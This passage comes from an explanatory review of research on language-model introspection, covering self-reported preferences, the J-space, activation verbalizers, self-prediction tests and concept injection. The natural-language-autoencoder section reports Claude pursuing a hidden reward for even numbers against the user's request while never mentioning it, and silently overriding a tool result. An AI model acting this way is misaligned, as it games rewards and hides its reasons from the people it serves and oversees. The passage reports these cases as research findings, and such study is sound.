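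To get the reports, the researchers showed the models two options, told them to imagine choosing as a particular agent, such as Macbeth, and asked only for the five weights. They asked ten times for each agent, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers. They then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. In another test, they trained the models on correct reports for all 100 agents and asked about new characters whose preferences the researchers had never instilled. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean had to rely on its own idea of what he would like.

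| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | Before training in reporting | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, native preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, native preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. That share rose from 29% to 55% for GPT-4o's instilled preferences. The trained models came close to the people in Morris and colleagues' studies of rental homes, though a correlation of 0.74 still allows many wrong reports.

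The models might have done this without drawing on any information about how they choose. Common sense could explain accurate reports of native preferences, though not of random weights. A model's choices for Jean Valjean and its report might both reflect what most people want from a cereal, and training in reporting might have taught it to put common sense into numbers more consistently. Atkinson and colleagues suspect something similar in the Qwen3 models, because all but the smallest reported their weights better than chance before any fine-tuning on preferences.

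A model might also imagine choosing and infer its weights from which option it leans towards, as the shopper did. The prompt invited this. But leaning towards one of two condos provides little information about five separate weights, so the model would have to consider more choices than the prompt gave it. It would have to do this within its activations, since it could write only the weights.

A more serious possibility is that the models learned about Macbeth rather than about themselves. Atkinson and colleagues treat such reports as a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses patterns across its training examples when none of those examples is in the conversation. Someone who reads 50 stories about Macbeth buying condos might learn that he likes high ceilings, and could then choose for him and describe his taste. That knowledge would be accurate and would cause both the choices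 and the report, but it would not be knowledge of how the reader's own mind weighs attributes.

The difference between the intended and the learned weights could help show what a model's reports are based on. If training left a model giving slightly too much weight to quietness when choosing condos, a report based only on the training examples would miss this, while a report based on how the model chooses would include it. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report the intended weights because they didn't want the models to succeed merely by learning to report such deviations. A follow-up could test whether the deviations appear in the reports of models that haven't been trained to report.

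Models can also learn to choose well without learning to give reports that match their choices. After Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the models chose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. The researchers have no explanation for this.

### The same parts for choosing and reporting

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether a report depends on what it describes. They use "introspection" only for self-reports that are both accurate and *grounded*, meaning the process described causes the report. If the same parts of a network drive both a choice and the report about it, that is evidence of grounding. A researcher can look for this overlap without knowing what the report says.

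The researchers started with their early and late copies of Qwen3-32B, of which only the later one reported its weights accurately. They chose a set of characters that neither copy had seen and, for each character, trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each copy. The two adapters in each pair had the same training data and starting point. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well and the reporting correlation was above 0.9 for the later copy and below 0.3 for the earlier one.

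Next, they scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and, separately, to reporting. They did this by turning the adapter up gradually from off to on and tracing the change in the model's predictions back to its parts. This gives two long lists of scores, which they compared using cosine similarity. The measure is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an adapter has just three parts, with scores of (3, 1, 0) for choosing. If its scores for reporting are (2, 1, 1), the similarity is

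(3×2 + 1×1 + 0×1) / (√10 × √6) ≈ 0.90

If the scores for reporting are (0, 1, 3), it is only 1/10, or 0.10.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. This fits the researchers' suspicion that accurate reports need the preferences to appear early.

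They checked the scores by switching off most of an adapter, keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task, and measuring how much of the adapter's effect remained on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

The method distinguishes groups better than individual models because scores varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10). If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.2 would reject about 30% of the accurate models and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues consider a high score good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but don't consider a low score strong evidence that they aren't. All the accurate models were built on the later copy, so some of the difference between the groups might come from its longer training rather than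 from grounding. The intervention reduces this concern because it directly shows that the accurate models reuse more of the same parts.

Shared parts would rule out an explanation that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour, as seems to have happened with the addition. But high similarity could also come from the model's knowledge about Macbeth, since a stored association between Macbeth and high ceilings could drive both the choice and the report. The test therefore supports something close to Lindsey's grounding criterion, but does not show that the model represents the weights as its own.

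### Alterations that models fail to report

Attribute weights are a small part of what goes on in a network. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can report changes to other parts of their computation. Ferrara gave eight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, test questions on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. For each question, Ferrara ran the model normally, then altered one component, such as a single attention head, and asked the model whether anything about its computation had changed, how sure it was, where the change was, and what kind of thing had changed.

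A model might get these questions right without noticing the specific change, so the design includes three controls:

- runs in which nothing changed, to catch models that always say "yes"
- random alterations, ideally ones that disrupt the model just as much, to catch models that notice only general damage
- a second copy of the model that sees only the visible text, to catch answers that anyone could work out from the output

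Ferrara measures detection as the chance that an altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing or always saying "yes" gives 0.5. The result across 11,216 pairs of runs was 0.5007, and a statistical test indicated that any real advantage was below 0.15 percentage points.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's activations, detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models that Ferrara studied most closely. Ferrara then fine-tuned one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report this kind of change and tested it on 100 new alterations and 100 unaltered runs. The model got all 200 right. Ferrara concludes that the information is present but is lost before it reaches the verbal report.

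Before that fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, so its detection score was exactly 0.5. But it was less confident in that answer when something had changed, and its confidence alone gave a score of 0.647. Some information about the change therefore affected the output, though it didn't change the answer. The constant answer also makes the very precise overall result less impressive, because it guarantees a score of 0.5 however many trials there are.

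Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that how well a model locates a change to its activations can depend heavily on the layer where the change is made. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, added a pattern to its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 37.7% of the time when they added the pattern at layer 6, and 89.6% of the time when they added an equally strong one at layer 0. So a model that fails to report an alteration at one layer may still be able to report alterations at another.

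However, this success may require very little. Rubin and colleagues also trained probes to find the altered sentence at different stages of the model's training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of the total, a probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. Even before training, when the weights were random, a probe was right 37.2% of the time. An untrained network presumably doesn't represent anything about itself, but the alteration still affects later activations in ways that can show where it was made.

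Probes like Ferrara's can recover a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't explicitly represent that fact, because a state can carry information that the model has no means of using. Ferrara is right that something is missing between the activations and the report, but the model may lack more than a way to put the information into words. It may never have formed a state representing that its computation had changed, and fine-tuning may have taught it to form one.

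### The J-space

Training also seems to separate information a model can put into words from information it only uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude models by looking for activation patterns that the model can talk about, whether or not it does.

They made small changes to the activations at each layer and calculated how these would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied texts. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *J* is the averaged effect on the final layer, and *U* is the table that a model uses to turn its final layer into scores for tokens, then the scores are roughly

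*U* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are the ones this pattern tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging picks out patterns that generally make a word easier to say, rather than ones that happened to lead to it in a single text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because *J* is a type of matrix called a Jacobian. The J-space consists of combinations of a few of these word patterns at a time. It typically holds around 25 of them and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

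In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the list. When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with the "Rugby" pattern, Claude said "Rugby". Across many categories, they split the pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the pattern, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

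This result is partly built into the method, since the researchers chose these patterns for their effect on what the model says. A test with an unspoken step is more convincing. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude says "8", and "spider" appears in the J-space before it answers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude said "6", a word they had not put in. In 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers also prevented that swap from altering the J-space later in the computation.

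Claude can also change what is in its J-space when asked. While it copied a sentence about an old painting and silently worked out 3² − 2, the J-space held "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared in the J-space less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

### What Claude uses without being able to say

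The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes these as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning.

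The most relevant test for unrepresented processes used line length. Claude can continue a text so that each new line breaks at about the same width as the earlier ones, which requires some measure of how many characters are in a line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". When they made the same change, it answered "65". The pattern held across eleven passages.

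So Claude can guide its behaviour by a quantity it can't report at the time, and form a reportable representation of it when a question calls for one. But the count is a fact about the text, and it must have been somewhere in the activations all along for Claude to break lines correctly. The J-space result doesn't show that Claude could do the same for something like an attribute weight, which may exist only in how its network weights turn one pattern of activations into another.

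Arithmetic shows where the limit might be. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If Claude reported these intermediate results, it could be right for the same reason as the person who multiplies 23 by 4 and reports 80 and 12. But the list doesn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. Swapping small numbers in the J-space also worked less well than swapping countries. The researchers suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that the patterns for number words don't match. The first possibility would help explain why Claude gave a textbook account of adding 36 and 59.

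To test the J-space's overall role, the researchers removed its most active patterns throughout a text. Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell close to zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in what it had written.

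Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares Claude's J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious in people by making it available to many parts of the brain at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, describe several close similarities in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The paper stresses that its results concern access consciousness, in Block's sense, and don't show that Claude feels anything. It also notes that the brain keeps information in its workspace by cycling signals through the same circuits, whereas Claude's J-space develops over a single pass through the layers and consists almost entirely of words.

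The J-lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, so it could easily miss something like "price counts for more than twice as much as quality". Nobody knows what determines which information enters the J-space. Most of the tests used Anthropic's models, though Anthropic says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

Most of the J-space's content is also not about Claude. "Spider" is a first-order representation, and a model can use it to answer a question without representing that it is thinking of a spider. Some other words may refer to Claude's own thinking. When Claude concentrated on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, "thinking" and "imagery" appeared along with "orange". When it failed to keep a forbidden thought out of its J-space, "damn" often appeared. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as a trace of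 metacognition, but accept that the instruction to suppress the thought, rather than the failure to suppress it, could have produced the word.

### When another system writes the description

Even if Claude can't put most of its activations into words, another model might be able to. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models to do this. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer of the target model at a single token and writes a description of them. The reconstructor then predicts the original activations from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close to the original.

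Both start as copies of the target model. Before the main training, the researchers teach them to link activations to summaries of the text that produced them, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. They measure success by comparing the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

success = 1 − (reconstructor's error / error from guessing the average)

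The evaluated systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured much but not all of the variation in the activations.

In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of the network supported this. In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted them back into activations and used the difference to adjust Claude's own activations. Claude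 then gave odd numbers more often.

The verbalizer also sometimes confabulates text that isn't there, such as naming a particular historical source when the passage was only about the same dynasty. Its claims about general themes are more reliable than its claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by comparing the descriptions with the text Claude had read. They can't check descriptions of Claude's beliefs this way, so they look for independent evidence.

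Even if the verbalizer's description were accurate, it would not be Claude's self-knowledge, because Claude doesn't receive it and can't use it. Claude would have given the same even number if nobody had run the verbalizer. The J-lens is also an outside instrument, so its list of words isn't self-knowledge either. The J-space is relevant to self-report because changing its contents changes what Claude says when asked. In the experiments on the sum and the even numbers, Claude's own account of what it did left out what the verbalizer described.

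The verbalizer began as a copy of Claude, which probably helps because it already handles concepts in much the same way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a model can learn to explain its own internals better than an explainer built from a different model can. But Claude might not know what the verbalizer describes, just as you might not know what your identical twin learned about your mind by reading your brain scans. If engineers gave Claude the verbalizer's description as text, Claude could report its state correctly. It would know about that state the way Song and colleagues' patient knows about the fever from the thermometer, and anyone else who read the description would know it too.

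## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could

Another model that can describe Claude's activations could perhaps also predict what Claude will do. Researchers can therefore test a model's self-knowledge much as Morris and colleagues tested people's, by giving a second model the same public evidence and asking it to predict the first model's behavior. If the second model predicts that behavior as well as the first model does, the first may still have privileged access, but the task did not require it.

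If the first model predicts its own behavior better than the outsider does, the result is harder to interpret. The outsider may have been less capable or seen too few examples. It may also have based its predictions on how it would behave itself. Studies of self-prediction have reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different outsiders.

### Predicting one's own next word

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own behaviour in imagined situations. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its response would be if it were given the text "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the word "if" and just complete the text. The models had to answer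 without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, the researchers gave them the actual text to complete to see how they responded.

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of text that were not in the training examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not seem to help the outsider.

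The training examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but the models also learned to predict how often they would give other answers. A model asked to name an animal might write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so its second character would be "a" 70% of the time. On questions like this, training Llama on examples of its own answers cut the average error in its predicted proportions from 23.0 to 8.7. The outsider's average error in predicting Llama was still 21.3 after training on the same examples.

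A model might still be predicting its behaviour from a memorised description of itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again, on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about imagined situations. This also changed how it responded to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Predictions based on an old description would have matched the old behaviour more often, so GPT-4o's predictions seem to depend at least partly on how it behaves now.

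Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response in its earlier layers and works out the second character of that response in later ones. This is much like the shopper imagining choices, and it would explain the method's failures. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Both depend on many words that the model has not yet produced.

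Models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, such as whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Even when a model's prediction about itself is correct, it describes only an output, such as the "u" in "Fuji", and not how the model would arrive at that answer.

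### Near twins as outsiders

A model's predictions might fit its own behaviour best simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to Binder's experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. The evidence for self-knowledge would be more convincing if a model predicted its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model did.

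They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. None received training in self-prediction. One experiment used pairs of sentences in which a small change makes one ungrammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's direct preference for the first sentence is

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

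where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. If the first is ten times as probable, the preference is log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers also asked the models questions such as which sentence is better English, and calculated a second preference from the probabilities of the two possible answers.

If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin. Song and colleagues found that models' answers matched the probabilities of close relatives about as well as their own, and those of unrelated models only slightly worse. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continues a text, and again their answers showed no special fit with their own probabilities. Some of the texts were nonsense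 or random strings of words, so that the models could not all agree just by knowing the right answer.

The researchers also tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than its similarity to itself would predict. This test seems too strict, because even a model with perfect access to its probabilities could fail it. Suppose a model's answers reported its probabilities perfectly. If those probabilities correlated at 0.9 with a very similar model's and at 0.5 with a less similar model's, so would the answers. The answers would correlate at 1 with the model's own probabilities, but the trend across the other two models already predicts this, so the test would find no special effect of self. The low correlations, and the lack of an advantage over closely related models, are better evidence against access.

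The questions were also about English, not about the model. A model can judge "The dogs barks" from its knowledge of grammar, without consulting how probable it finds the sentence. The larger models were more accurate when asked than when the researchers compared their probabilities. The study is good evidence against treating a model's judgements about language as reports of its probabilities, but it doesn't show what a model can say about itself.

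### Explaining one's own activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* keeps the target model fixed and trains an "explainer", either a copy of the target or a different model.

In one task, the explainer receives a pattern from the target's activations and describes what the pattern responds to. If it responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description is "city names". The outsider receives the same pattern, so neither explainer has private evidence, and the task tests which one interprets it better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same patterns. But the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than being the same model. Similarity also made learning faster. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores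 on various measures, compared with 24–66% for Qwen.

The other two tasks are about what causes the target's answers. In the first, the researchers replace some activations from "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer changes and to what. In the second, the target sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

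| Explainer, with Qwen3-8B as the target | Swapped activations, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint task resembles the problem of the student who said "Tide" and could not tell whether the word pairs had mattered. A model might find out whether a hint mattered by simulating how it would answer without the hint, and a copy of the model is well placed to run that simulation. However, the outsider here came from another model family, so a close relative of Qwen might have done as well as Qwen did.

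Success with hints may also not carry over to other influences. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They looked for influences that nobody had planted. For instance, when Gemma-3-27B explained some code, it misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained models to predict how such edits would affect the models' own behaviour. The models also improved on hints, which were not in the training, but the researchers don't take this to imply privileged access.

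They also gave an outside agent tools for reading a model's activations, including a verbalizer like the one built for Claude. With these tools, the agent predicted the effects of edits no better than from the conversation alone. The verbalizer's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour it affected. But where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions included a statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

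### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a self-advantage in models that they had not trained to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of one's own response, up to the tenth
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma one would take after reasoning at length
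- working out which of five versions of a question led to one's response
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word

On average, a model did better than other models when it was itself the target (*p* = 0.021). But the other models, unlike the outsiders in Binder's study, had not been trained on the target's behaviour, and the researchers did not control for similarity. The clue task also provides little evidence, because every model scored above 90%.

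The most striking result came from the dilemma task, in which GPT-5.2 predicted, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its later choices than its immediate choices were. But this may not be self-knowledge. When Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B on the same task, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its later choices from that analysis alone, without using any information about its own habits.

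*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether models' explanations of their answers help others predict the models' behavior. In every model family tested, a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Models that reason before answering might have an advantage because they can see that reasoning, but the result also held for Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first. This is some evidence that models contribute information about themselves, though a closely related model might have written equally useful explanations.

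*Strangers to Themselves* reaches the opposite conclusion about behaviour in more realistic situations. Twelve model configurations, including frontier models, predicted how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. They did about as well when asked about AI agents in general (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35). Given a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model also predicted that model's behaviour better (0.28) than the model itself did (0.19).

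These results would show little if all the models behaved alike, because then there would be nothing special for each to know. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. If a model's behaviour correlates at *r* with the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the specific share is

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, for example, it is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 in tests of which subjects a model finds hard, but about 0.97 in tests of whether models acting as agents follow policies. Even in the policy tests, where there was much for a model to know about itself, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22. However, the models saw only the opening of each task and had to forecast a long interaction.

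A capable outsider can judge some facts about a model more easily than the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness, and in one version of the test Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Whether an answer is correct depends on the subject as well as on the model, so knowing the subject better can matter more than being the model that answered.

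### Using self-knowledge without reporting it

A model might be able to use information about itself but not describe it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use with animals, which can't report their thoughts. In one of them, the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or leave it to the teammate. A model with some sense of its own confidence should delegate the questions it tends to get wrong.

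A model could also delegate well by judging which questions look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty and, for some models, their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still delegated more of the questions they had previously got wrong, but the strongest remaining correlation was 0.3. For models whose answer probabilities were available, delegation correlated more strongly with their earlier uncertainty, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore either member alone, and only on two of the question sets.

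In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. Ackerman tells it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose another. To do this deliberately, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared this with a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Several models changed their answers more often when they had to, but at best about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions examined that Ackerman could not explain by other strategies, such as choosing randomly or picking implausible answers.

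These games don't rely on a model's descriptions of itself, which can be fluent but empty, and the second game fits the idea that models simulate their own responses. Neither game compares the model with another model trained to predict it. This is a serious gap in the Delegate Game because a capable outsider can predict a model's mistakes about as well as the model itself can.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

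Another kind of test uses labels that seem to require access to activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) records a model's activations as the model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". It then labels each sentence high or low according to how far the activations point in a chosen direction. The model sees labelled examples and predicts the label of a new sentence. Because the labels come from inside the model, success looks like knowledge of its own states.

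But the sentence may be enough to predict the label. Singh and colleagues tested this for directions along which the activations vary most. They trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before its layers had processed them, and gave the classifiers as many labelled examples as the model had. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. An outsider could therefore succeed by learning what the sentences in each group have in common.

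The original researchers had also used a direction that separates ethical from unethical actions, but a model could guess those labels from the meaning of the sentences. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction, so it was still a real feature of the activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

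A defender could reply that models may have access only to meaningful directions. People and animals in neurofeedback experiments, which inspired this test, also find it easier to learn signals that follow the natural patterns of their brain activity. So the failure with shuffled labels doesn't show that models lack access to their activations, but because the classifiers succeeded, the original results give no reason to think models have it.

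*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test designed to make shallow pattern matching harder. The researchers give a model text that contradicts one of its beliefs, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. They measure how strongly the activations favour each city, sort these strengths into three groups, and ask the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers whose only input was two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers predicted the strength of the original belief correctly 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on simple properties such as how common a name is.

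*In-Context Neurofeedback* tests under stricter conditions whether models can both predict and control their activations. It likewise concludes that earlier positive results don't rule out superficial mechanisms.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main comparisons by whether the researchers trained the model for the task and which outsider they used.

| Test | Trained for it? | Outsider | Better with itself? |
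|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: properties of short responses | Yes | Different model, same training | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues: sycophancy | Yes | Different model, same training | No |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*: activation patterns | Yes | Close relatives and other models | Only against less similar models |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*: swapped activations and hints | Yes | Different family, same training | Yes |
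| *Generalized Correctness Models*: own correctness | Yes | Different family, same training | No |
| Song and colleagues: judgements about language | No | Near twins and other models | No |
| Naphade and colleagues: Introspect-Bench | No | Other models without training on the target | Yes, on average |
| *Strangers to Themselves*: behaviour across situations | No | Other models and general questions about AI | No |
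| Singh and colleagues: labels from activations | No, only examples in the prompt | Classifier that sees only the input | No |

Much of a model's advantage over an outsider seems to come from training, since the clearest advantages appear in models that could barely do the task beforehand. An outsider with the same training gained less, so the model seems to have learned to use something it already had. But training is not enough, because trained models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy or correctness. Models do best when the answer depends on their own quirks and they can work it out in a single pass through the layers, as with the second character of "Fuji".

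This fits with the poor results for behaviour across situations, which a model can't simulate in one pass. *Strangers to Themselves* also tested fine-tuning on records of a model's own behaviour. The fine-tuning improved predictions of that behaviour but not of behaviour in general. It also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to act. The predictions of Binder's retrained GPT-4o matched its changed behaviour better, perhaps because it could simulate a short response each time.

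The choice of outsider explains most of the remaining conflict between results. Models tend to predict themselves better than outsiders that are unlike them or know little about them, but not better than closely related models. A model that only matches its near twin may still be drawing on information that an ordinary outsider lacks. Similarly, if your identical twin predicts your order in a restaurant by asking herself what she would like, she is relying on a mind much like yours rather than on public evidence about you. Lindsey interprets the conflict in a similar way, concluding that models do predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions. On this interpretation, the results don't show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

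As Binder and colleagues point out, an outsider who can run the model could give it the real prompt and look at the second character. That takes about as much computation as asking the model, so the model's advantage would probably fail the standard that Song and colleagues proposed in their work on temperature.

A model can also learn only a limited amount through simulation about processes it never represented. By comparing its likely answers with and without a hint, it could discover that the hint mattered, whereas many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants could not detect such influences on themselves. But the comparison would not reveal which steps led from the hint to the answer.

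## Whether models detect states planted in them

In concept injection, a researcher adds a known pattern to a model's activations, asks the model about it, and checks the report against the pattern. When researchers compare a model's reports with its choices instead, they have to infer from the choices what happened inside it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the concept injection test in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to digital neurosurgery.

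### Adding a concept to the activations

Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Much of that pattern has nothing to do with bread, because the model would compute something similar for any prompt of this form. Lindsey therefore subtracts the average pattern for the same prompt with other words. If *h* stands for the activations at that layer, the concept vector *v* is

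*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words)

In a different conversation, Lindsey then adds a multiple of this vector to whatever the model is computing at the same layer:

new *h* = *h* + *α* × *v*

The number *α* is the strength of the injection. If a layer had only three activations, *h* = (2, 0, 1), and the vector were (0, 1, −1), injecting it at a strength of 2 would change the activations to (2, 2, −1). The later layers then use these changed activations in their computations.

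Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The prompt is the same on every trial, so if the model answers differently when there is an injection, the activations must be responsible. The test therefore meets Lindsey's requirement that a report depend on the state it describes.

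Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model writes coherently, names the injected concept correctly, and says it detects something before naming the concept. The last requirement excludes models that learn about the injection from their own words.

### One trial in five

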